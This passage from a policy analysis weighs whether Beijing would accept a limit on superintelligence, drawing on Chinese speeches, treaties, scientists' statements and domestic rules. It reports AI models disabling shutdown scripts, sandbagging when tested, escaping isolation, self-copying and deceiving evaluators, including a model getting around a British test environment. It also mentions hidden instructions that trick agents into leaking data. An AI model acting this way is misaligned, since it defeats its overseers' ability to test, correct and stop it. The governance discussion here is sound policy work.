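Immediately after demanding human control, in the same observation, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and objected to any country putting its own security ahead of everyone else's. The obvious target is US export controls on chips, which Washington justifies on national security grounds, though Xi mentioned neither chips nor the United States. The placement suggests that he regards equal access to technology as part of security, not as a separate trade dispute. If so, an American offer of a cap that left the chip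 controls in place would meet only half of what Xi asked for.

The support for open source is harder to reconcile with the passage on control, because no emergency-response system can recall an open-weight model once it is released. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China takes the speech as a sign that Beijing isn't ready to give up open source despite its safety worries. Popular Chinese models give Beijing a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Schaefer also expects stricter testing before release and tighter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. On this account, the leadership is worried enough to put more burdens on Chinese companies, but not enough to change its strategy.

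The metaphors Chinese officials use for AI have changed too. In 2023 Zhang warned against AI turning into "a runaway wild horse". In 2026 Xi used the image of a "fine steed" that "gallops with both speed and stability".

### The chair's statement

In July 2026 China also published the fifteen-point *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), which is more specific about risk than Xi's speech. China issued it in its own name as host, so the delegations from more than 100 countries and organisations did not have to agree on every line, and it does not bind them.

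Four of the points are mainly about danger. The seventh repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring and emergency response. The eighth warns that advances in frontier AI threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and calls on leading AI companies worldwide to "advance R&D with prudence", add guardrails to their models and deploy them safely. The ninth calls for defined limits on what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) may decide, and for records of what they have done. The tenth calls for global crisis mechanisms against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI.

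"Prudence" in research and development is the closest either July 2026 text comes to restraint in building AI, as opposed to using it. It still falls well short of a limit, because the statement does not specify what a prudent company would refrain from doing and puts the responsibility on companies, not states. The phrase "global leading AI enterprises" would cover Chinese laboratories, but it would also cover the American companies that were ahead of them, so China gives up little by making the request.

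Other points mainly promote growth. The third encourages open-source development "in a responsible manner", a small qualification that Xi's speech lacks. The fifth recommends large computing clusters in regions rich in renewable energy. The twelfth calls for stable supply chains and a fair chance for companies from all countries to compete, which is another objection to export controls.

### WAICO's members and powers

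WAICO is the only project in this record that China has taken from proposal to ratified treaty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Li proposed it in July 2025 and Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of the month.

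China's legislature ratified the World AI Cooperation Agreement on 6 November, Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. China was the first founding member to ratify, out of 38 at the time, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

The membership limits what the organisation could do about superintelligence. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members as of August 2026. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and Iran, but not the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. China is the only member with a laboratory near the frontier. Joining does not necessarily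 mean taking China's side. Kazakhstan signed up within a month of joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for chips and AI.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. Its purposes include widening access to AI, creating a non-discriminatory environment for developing it, and addressing its risks together. The organisation is meant to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, build skills, coordinate strategies and technical standards, encourage open source and work with the UN. None of these functions involves inspecting laboratories, licensing models, counting chips or punishing a member. Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI, so the Chinese armed forces are outside its scope.

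A Council of all the members is supposed to decide by consensus, but if it cannot, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, so with 38 members, 26 would have to be present, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. China has no veto and could in principle lose a vote, which it could not do on the consensus council in MIRI's draft treaty. China probably gave up little sovereignty by accepting these rules, because it proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters, the members have little power to impose anything burdensome, and any member may leave after a year's notice.

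Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding principles on AI, and notes that the UN is not negotiating any. But Ma Zhaoxu of China's foreign ministry said in 2025 that the organisation would begin with technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Even binding WAICO rules would cover China but not the United States, and these are the two countries that a cap most needs to cover.

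Schaefer interprets WAICO as a bid to compete with Washington over global rules and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She doubts it will gain real momentum until a wider range of countries joins. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative and asks whether members will adopt Chinese standards in practice. If these are Beijing's aims, China's ratification is a sign of commercial and diplomatic ambition and gives almost no evidence about its attitude to a cap.

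### Why Beijing wants the UN to make the rules

China has named the UN as the proper forum for AI rules since Zhang's remarks in 2023. The chair's statement gives the UN "the central role", while Xi's speech recognises its "important role". China also led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, which was about building countries' skills and infrastructure rather than the risks of advanced models.

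The UN has two new AI bodies, a 40-member scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Neither can bind anyone. Tanner and colleagues note that the panel's chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations in its first report. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. Magliveras writes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

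A sceptic can therefore say that China keeps asking for rules from an institution that cannot produce them. The UN also suits Beijing because China has a veto in the Security Council and, in the General Assembly, can appeal to a majority of developing countries whose first concern is access. When the organisers of the Dialogue asked for views beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis on development therefore matched the priorities of most of its audience.

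A less cynical explanation is that China tends to prefer the UN on other subjects too, and its objection to letting a few rich countries decide is widely shared. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, telling the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The United States also made no proposal in Geneva for China to refuse. It sent a working-level official, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty.

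China could negotiate a cap with the United States and still keep to its stated position on the UN by taking the agreement there afterward. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, working out most of it between themselves before the General Assembly endorsed it in 1968. A lasting arrangement run by China and the United States alone would be harder for China to defend after three years of Chinese speeches against exclusive clubs.

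### Rising concern or free words

On the hopeful reading, these texts show that China's leaders have become more worried and want a global agreement. Xi launched the Initiative himself in 2023, so some advocates' claim that the warnings come from increasingly senior people is only partly right. It does hold for plain language about control. An ambassador spoke of risks beyond human control in July 2023, three years later the general secretary asked for measures against loss of control, and *Qiushi* went further in November 2026.

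The Third Plenum's clause on oversight and Xi's instructions to the Politburo are the better evidence for this reading, because they are the two texts that weren't written to please a foreign audience.

On the other reading, China gives up nothing by making these statements, and they serve other purposes. None of the eleven texts names a capability, a model size or a line of research that China would forgo. Most of the texts written for foreigners complain about American restrictions, sometimes beside the warnings about control. The precise promises are about training places and weather forecasts. Beijing has been asking for an early global framework since at least April 2025 without publishing a draft, although WAICO went from proposal to signed treaty in less than a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because China could found WAICO without Washington but would need it for a framework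 on frontier AI.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The first is mainly about whether China's leaders believe in the danger, and the second is about what they would give up to reduce it. A leadership that was sincerely worried, but behind its rival in AI and distrustful of it, might produce these same documents.

These texts give little support to the objection that Beijing would refuse any limit, since no official rejects one in them. They offer no useful evidence on whether it would cheat. They do suggest that Beijing would sign only on terms others might reject. Since 2023 it has asked for equal rules and an end to technology restrictions, and both the Initiative and WAICO's principles include respect for national sovereignty, which Chinese negotiators could cite against foreign inspectors. Beijing could drop any of these positions in a negotiation, but it has been repeating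 them to developing countries whose support it wants, and a retreat would risk some of that support.

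## What Chinese scientists have signed, and their access to the leadership

Some Chinese scientists have signed much stronger statements than their government has, including a call to prohibit superintelligence, and several of them advise that government. Advocates of a treaty take this as a sign that the leadership may be moving toward similar positions. Whether they are right depends on what the scientists signed and how much their advice influences the leadership.

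### The two letters of 2023

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed it. Communications Today's *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race* reported that a group of experts from mainland China and Hong Kong had joined the call. The pause would have had little effect on Chinese laboratories, because none had matched GPT-4 at the time. It would have held back American companies and given Chinese ones six months to catch up.

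In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not propose any specific measures. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 early signatories. They were Zeng, Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Center's list of signatories also includes the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none of the three Chinese experts ran a leading laboratory.

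### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023, four scientists began IDAIS, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western experts agree on a joint statement. The two Chinese founders are Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The other two are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. IDAIS has published the signatories of the first four statements. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang signed the fifth.

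| Meeting | What the statement asks for | Signatories at Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance; registration and audits of advanced systems | 4: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, and the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines; registration of large training runs | 13, including the first four, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research |
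| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states; proof from developers that systems will not cross red lines; research on verification | 11, including Yao, Zeng, Xue, Fu and Zhipu's chief scientist |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety testing; global red lines that others can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start | 15, including Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu, a co-founder of StepFun and two people from the industry ministry's research academy |
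| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks; legal thresholds for testing models and delaying their release | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, among others |

The Beijing statement is the most specific of the five about what AI must never do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out these lines:

- **Replication and improvement:** no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance.
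- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

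The first line comes closest to a limit on superintelligence, because it restricts recursive self-improvement. But it exempts improvement that people approve and assist with, which covers the way leading laboratories now use AI to write most of their code. To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Developers could still cross those thresholds if they registered. Countries would also have to pass an international audit of their regulations before their companies could sell AI abroad. China has not accepted anything as intrusive as that audit in any official text.

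On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, among them, and reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is the scientists' own account, and it does not name the officials. None of the official texts that followed includes the five lines as prohibitions.

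Sixteen months later, the Shanghai signatories wrote that some AI systems already had the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This suggests that some systems had crossed the deception line or come close to it. The signatories asked for better testing and verifiable red lines, but did not call on anyone to stop.

The London statement is mostly about terrorists and criminals, and mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the risks ahead. But the full text, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) carries in Chinese and English, calls for thresholds set by "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". It also says that delaying release is particularly important for open-weight models. This demand would burden Chinese companies, because China's laboratories depend more on open release than their American rivals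 do. The statement is therefore harder for a Chinese scientist to sign than the 2023 pause letter, yet Zhang's institute still published it in China.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The strongest text is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed it, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. People often associate Zeng Yi with the statement, but his signature is unconfirmed.

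A Chinese company head may have signed too. The organisers' newsletter, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, lists "Peng Zhang" among executives of AI companies without naming the company. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu and had signed the Beijing red lines, is the most likely candidate, but the name is common.

The statement does not mention governments, a treaty, a compute threshold or inspections. Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A Chinese scientist could therefore sign it and still oppose American inspectors in Chinese data centres or a cap that froze an American lead.

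Yao also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, which asked governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. Governments had not done so by early December 2026. Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, sat on the steering committee for the AI safety report *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), all in an individual capacity.

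### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association gives several of these people a shared platform. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, traced its origins through interviews and Chinese documents. After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese experts wanted one too. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes during 2024 and appeared to be competing for the national role. The government did not choose between them. In February 2025 the experts launched CnAISDA at a side event of the Paris AI summit, as a network of existing bodies. (MIRI's memo dates it to June 2025, which is when the Carnegie paper came out.)

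Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. The listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Yao, Xue and Zeng are its leading scientific figures, and Fu Ying has promoted it publicly, although she does not appear on its website.

CnAISDA has little authority. It cannot order a Chinese company to delay a release, and although some of its members test models, the association itself does not appear to. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Fu said CnAISDA had government support but did not name the ministry responsible. Its main job is to represent China in talks with other countries' institutes.

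The association presents itself slightly differently in English and Chinese. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one. The English version of a document from the Paris launch proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that might threaten human existence. The Chinese version proposes to give early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. A reader who relied on the English would think the group had asked for something more precise than the Chinese version does.

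Singer and colleagues think the group "may be influencing" China's leadership. They cite the Third Plenum's clause on AI oversight and Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response at the April 2025 Politburo session. But this argument rests mainly on timing and resemblance, and Chinese officials use much the same wording for floods and epidemics. The Carnegie paper also says that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to have a place in international discussions.

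The paper proposed judging the group's influence by whether top leaders engaged seriously with frontier safety at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang's call there for a global framework might count as serious engagement, but the action plan released that day gave China no specific safety duty, so the second condition was not met.

In 2021 an advisory committee of the science ministry, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that called for AI to always be under human control. The government's 2023 Initiative made the same demand, and Xi repeated it in Shanghai in 2026. Advisers may have supplied the phrase, or officials may have given it to them. Either way, within five years the top leadership had adopted an idea that experts had endorsed, though it didn't have to give anything up to do so.

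### Zeng Yi in the state press

On 12 February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried English excerpts from Zeng's January dialogue with the People's Daily commentator Peng Fei, under the heading "Better slow than sorry". In the excerpts, Zeng argues that it is better "to slow down a bit" to lay a foundation for safety. He says that the countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development "in the absence of rules". The word "prohibition" appears only in the editor's note, which mentions the October letter, so advocates go too far when they describe the interview, as they sometimes do, as an argument for prohibition.

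Zeng also defines superintelligence differently from most advocates of a treaty. In his definition, it would surpass humans in every respect, resemble a living thing and develop a consciousness of its own. An unconscious system that outperformed every human researcher would therefore not count as superintelligence. Zeng's preferred solution is to build such an AI differently, with empathy and a moral sense.

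The note above the excerpts says that the views "don't necessarily represent those of China Daily". Newspapers in many countries put similar disclaimers above opinion articles, so this one isn't evidence that Beijing disapproved, but it does mean that nobody can quote the interview as policy. The government could benefit from this, because foreign readers see a thoughtful Chinese scientist worrying about superintelligence while Beijing promises nothing. The original in the People's Daily is better evidence of the leadership's attitude, because Party editors probably wouldn't have printed it if the leadership considered a slowdown an unacceptable subject.

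On 29 April 2026 Zeng and Xue joined a panel on existential risk hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. According to MIRI, Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, and no practical way to do so. Xue spoke about coordination, complaining that existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented". Neither remark committed China to a limit. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) found that a prominent Chinese commentary on the event appeared on several sites and reported Sanders's proposal for a treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements.

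### What other Chinese researchers and readers think

A few well-known scientists may not be typical. Soon after the pause letter appeared, Zeng and three colleagues surveyed 566 people across China through an anonymous online questionnaire. By 4 April 2023, Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had these results:

| View of the proposed pause | Share of respondents |
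|---|---|
| Supported a six-month pause on systems above GPT-4 | 27.4% |
| Supported a six-month pause on all large models | 5.7% |
| Opposed a pause | 30.6% |
| Thought a pause would not work | 29.5% |

About 91% of respondents wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance frameworks for every large model used in public services. Among those working on large models, nearly 46% opposed the pause, but 81% supported mandatory frameworks. Most respondents (86%) expected large models to be good for society.

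The sample was not representative. Over 92% of respondents had heard of "giant AI models" when many people had not. One of the scientists running the survey had also signed the letter it asked about. The survey is more than three years old and predates DeepSeek's success in 2025, which may have made Chinese researchers less willing to stop. Even so, the pattern fits the official texts described earlier, which also favour regulation and continued development.

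Western warnings about superintelligence now reach a large Chinese audience. Duff studied 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays, including Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. Each of those two essays probably reached more than a million Chinese readers through this coverage. About 85% of the sources took no position on the essays' arguments, so the coverage shows interest in the essays but not agreement with them.

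Many of the sources also cut the politics. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, though it is a central theme of all four essays. One financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but omitted a paragraph that described the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks editors mostly made these cuts themselves. State-affiliated bodies paid little attention to the essays. One state news outlet covered two of them, and one state-backed think tank discussed another. Duff concludes that the state has no settled position on transformative AI, which leaves room for outside ideas but also means that the coverage doesn't indicate what Beijing would sign.

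### From the scientists to the leadership

The case for treating the scientists as a signal of the leadership's views begins with their posts. Xue advises the State Council. Zeng sits on a national committee for AI governance and is dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025). Xi praised Yao in a public letter in 2024. A few weeks later, Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He has kept his posts and his public platform since then.

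The regulator's forum has carried similar warnings. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report that Zeng co-led for the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises. The report warned that advanced AI could threaten "even human survival" and discussed loss of control as systems approach superintelligence. The Cyberspace Administration may not share that view, but it evidently did not object to being associated with it.

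The lists for the first four IDAIS meetings include 25 people at Chinese institutions, but six of them supplied 19 of the 43 signatures. The group of signatories has broadened since the Ditchley meeting. Two people from the industry ministry's research academy signed in 2025, even though a cap on compute would hurt the companies that ministry looks after. Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun have each had a signatory, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent appears on any of the four lists.

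Sceptics add that Chinese academics have learned to say what foreign colleagues and journals want to hear. That doubt is reasonable for a statement signed at an English country house, but less convincing for Yao's speech in Shanghai or Zeng's dialogue in the People's Daily. Ideas have also passed from Chinese academics to their foreign colleagues. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later, the Venice signatories made that phrase the centre of their statement.

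Not all Chinese experts who take superintelligence seriously want to stop it. In July 2026 Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, which calls superintelligence a "leap of being" that undermines traditional ideas about risk. It recommends ethical contracts between people and intelligent machines, with a human committee making the final decisions. Officials could use this proposal as a respectable Chinese alternative to a ban.

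The biggest weakness in the inference is that scientists can have access to the leadership without persuading it. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Li Qiang and Xi. The leadership hears from people who want to build more powerful AI as well as from people who fear it, and its published plans still focus mainly on development.

The signatures are therefore fairly good evidence that senior officials in Beijing have heard the case for extreme risk from people they respect. This matters because Tegmark's argument depends on Beijing fearing a loss of control. The signatures are much weaker evidence that China would accept a cap. For more than a year, the government has let its scientists call for a prohibition without endorsing one, and it could keep doing so whether it meant to sign a treaty or refuse.

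## What the Party restricts at home

Tegmark's argument that China would stop uncontrollable AI out of self-interest assumes that the Party fears such AI as it fears any other rival for power. Domestic regulation is a good test of that assumption, because Beijing can restrict its own companies without waiting for Washington. If fear of uncontrollable AI drives policy, Chinese rules should restrict what companies may build, and officials should enforce those rules even when enforcement is expensive.

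### From algorithm filing to public launch

The system began with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news or video feed. Since March 2022, a company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people has had to file it with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launch, along with its own safety assessment. Rules on deepfakes extended this duty in January 2023.

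Interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and turned filing into something close to a licence. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public goes through these steps:

1. It samples its training data and drops any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It tests the model on banks of questions and writes up the results as a safety assessment.
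3. It applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews the assessment and can try the model itself.
4. The national office makes its own review and issues a filing number, and the company can launch.
5. The company displays the model's name and number to users and keeps monitoring what the model produces.

An app that only uses someone else's filed model needs a lighter, local registration. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October 2026, including 133 in September and October, and another 955 apps had registered.

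Since September 2025, companies have also had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. These rules make fakes easier to trace, but they don't limit how capable a model can be.

The filing duty depends on a service's influence over the public, not on the power of its model. The 2023 measures exempt anything that a company or institute develops without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore train a model far more capable than anything on the market and use it for AI research without filing it. Treaty advocates fear this use because recursive self-improvement would probably happen inside a laboratory before any launch.

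### What the tests check

In February 2024, the standards committee TC260 set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, and the government made them a national standard the following year. The 2024 document lists 31 risks.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful rumours |
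| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age |
| Commercial wrongdoing | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets |
| Harm to individuals' rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Serious errors in medical advice |
| Dangerous capability | 0 | Help with biological weapons, hacking, deceiving testers |

The first group contains the openly political offences. It makes up about a quarter of the list, but the scoring gives it extra weight. Each company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, drawn only from the first two groups, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. A second bank of 500 contains questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. A company therefore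 cannot pass by making its model avoid every sensitive subject. An October 2023 draft also told developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test for any of these.

The political tests seem to work. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reviews experiments in which leading Chinese models, when asked about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi, refused to answer, gave evasive answers or repeated the official line. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that some of what the Chinese state counts as AI safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

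Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), a group of four specialists, assessed the Chinese industry after the July 2026 conference in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* also found that regulators concentrated on content and not on catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and that laboratories treated safety as a matter of compliance. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), an American think tank, says that a Chinese developer worries more about a violation involving politically sensitive content than about a future capability threshold, because the violation could endanger the business.

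China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave the security services' ranking of six kinds of AI risk in a September 2026 essay, which SCSP summarises. Chen put political security first, warning that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slower development.

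The Party's fear of losing control is therefore real, but most of its rules address losing control of society through what people read, watch and share. A cap on superintelligence would require the leadership to fear losing control of the AI itself, and a government can fear losing control of society for decades without developing that fear.

### Official work on extreme risk

Chinese regulators have begun to write about the second fear too. The main text is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has revised every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) presents the first version in English and describes it as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 Initiative. The Straits Times reported that this version already said future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware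 and compete with humans for control.

Version 2.0 added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked the principle to human survival. Version 2.0 also began grading risks by severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses actual incidents in more detail, describing models that rewrote or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of isolation into real outside systems. The committee warns that these behaviours could defeat both human intervention and safety testing. It also says that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can repair every copy afterwards, a frank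 admission from a Chinese standards body given that the country's laboratories depend on open release.

The same document makes innovation and development "the first priority" (*diyi yaowu*, 第一要务). It grades risk by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A level of intelligence could in theory become a threshold, but the principles set no ceiling on it and call only for research into shared guidelines for catastrophic risks. The document also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A Chinese official could therefore cite the framework to support both taking loss of control seriously and building more chips.

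None of the three versions is binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought version 2.0 might still preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that over 350 people from more than 200 organisations met in Shanghai in May to discuss 16 proposed national standards.

Agents have received the most attention in 2026. In March, official bodies issued a series of warnings about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that users nickname "the lobster". The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew over a million views on the social network RedNote, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The warnings covered malicious plug-ins, the spread of misinformation, and hidden instructions that trick an agent into leaking data.

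In May the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines that tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's misbehaviour, and that leave the final decision with users. The Straits Times noted that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. That phrase can describe an agent that deletes the wrong files, so it need not mean the loss of control that worries Tegmark. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a TC260 report on agents. The report also deals mainly with leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, though it suggests limits on how much an agent may do by itself.

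Two higher-ranking texts are vaguer. The national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, includes AI safety among the subjects officials should prepare for. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a clause on AI that covers support for research and better risk monitoring. Neither restricts what a company may train, and according to AI Safety in China, the clause created no new binding duties.

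*AI Safety in China #24* reports that in November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a major think tank under the industry ministry, acknowledged the risk from AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. Official opinion on loss of control may have moved since then, as *Qiushi* printed its warning about human survival a year later, but no comparable ranking has replaced this one.

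### The Shanghai laboratory's red lines

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced the nearest thing in China to a stopping rule. In July 2025 it published tests of leading Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-copying, and collusion between AI systems. Each area can have a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and the developer should suspend development, deployment or both if it crosses a red line.

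No model had crossed a red line, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models had crossed those for deception and self-copying. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the laboratory's results similar to his own company's.

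These evaluations are real technical work on the risks that a treaty would address, and a state-backed institute has written down the principle that some results should halt development. But the laboratory does not police other developers, and it tested models from the first half of 2025, which are now far out of date. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times. China's binding tests for public chatbots do not check for this behavior.

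Other evidence suggests that the laboratory's practice has not spread far. The Russian trade site SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026) ("Cheaper, meaner and no snivelling") reported that only nine of 857 releases, about 1%, had a public risk assessment before launch. Companies may test without publishing, however, as DeepSeek reportedly does. CAICT runs its own safety evaluations but invites companies to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Richard Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that a state benchmark announced in July 2026 targeted data leaks and false answers.

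### Which measures officials can enforce

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on research by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, Kwan Yee Ng arranges Chinese policy in layers, from binding regulation down to voluntary standards. The summary below sorts the measures the same way and shows whether each one deals with extreme risk.

| Measure | Can officials punish a breach? | Does it deal with loss of control or catastrophic misuse? |
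|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (2022) and generative AI measures (2023) | Yes | No |
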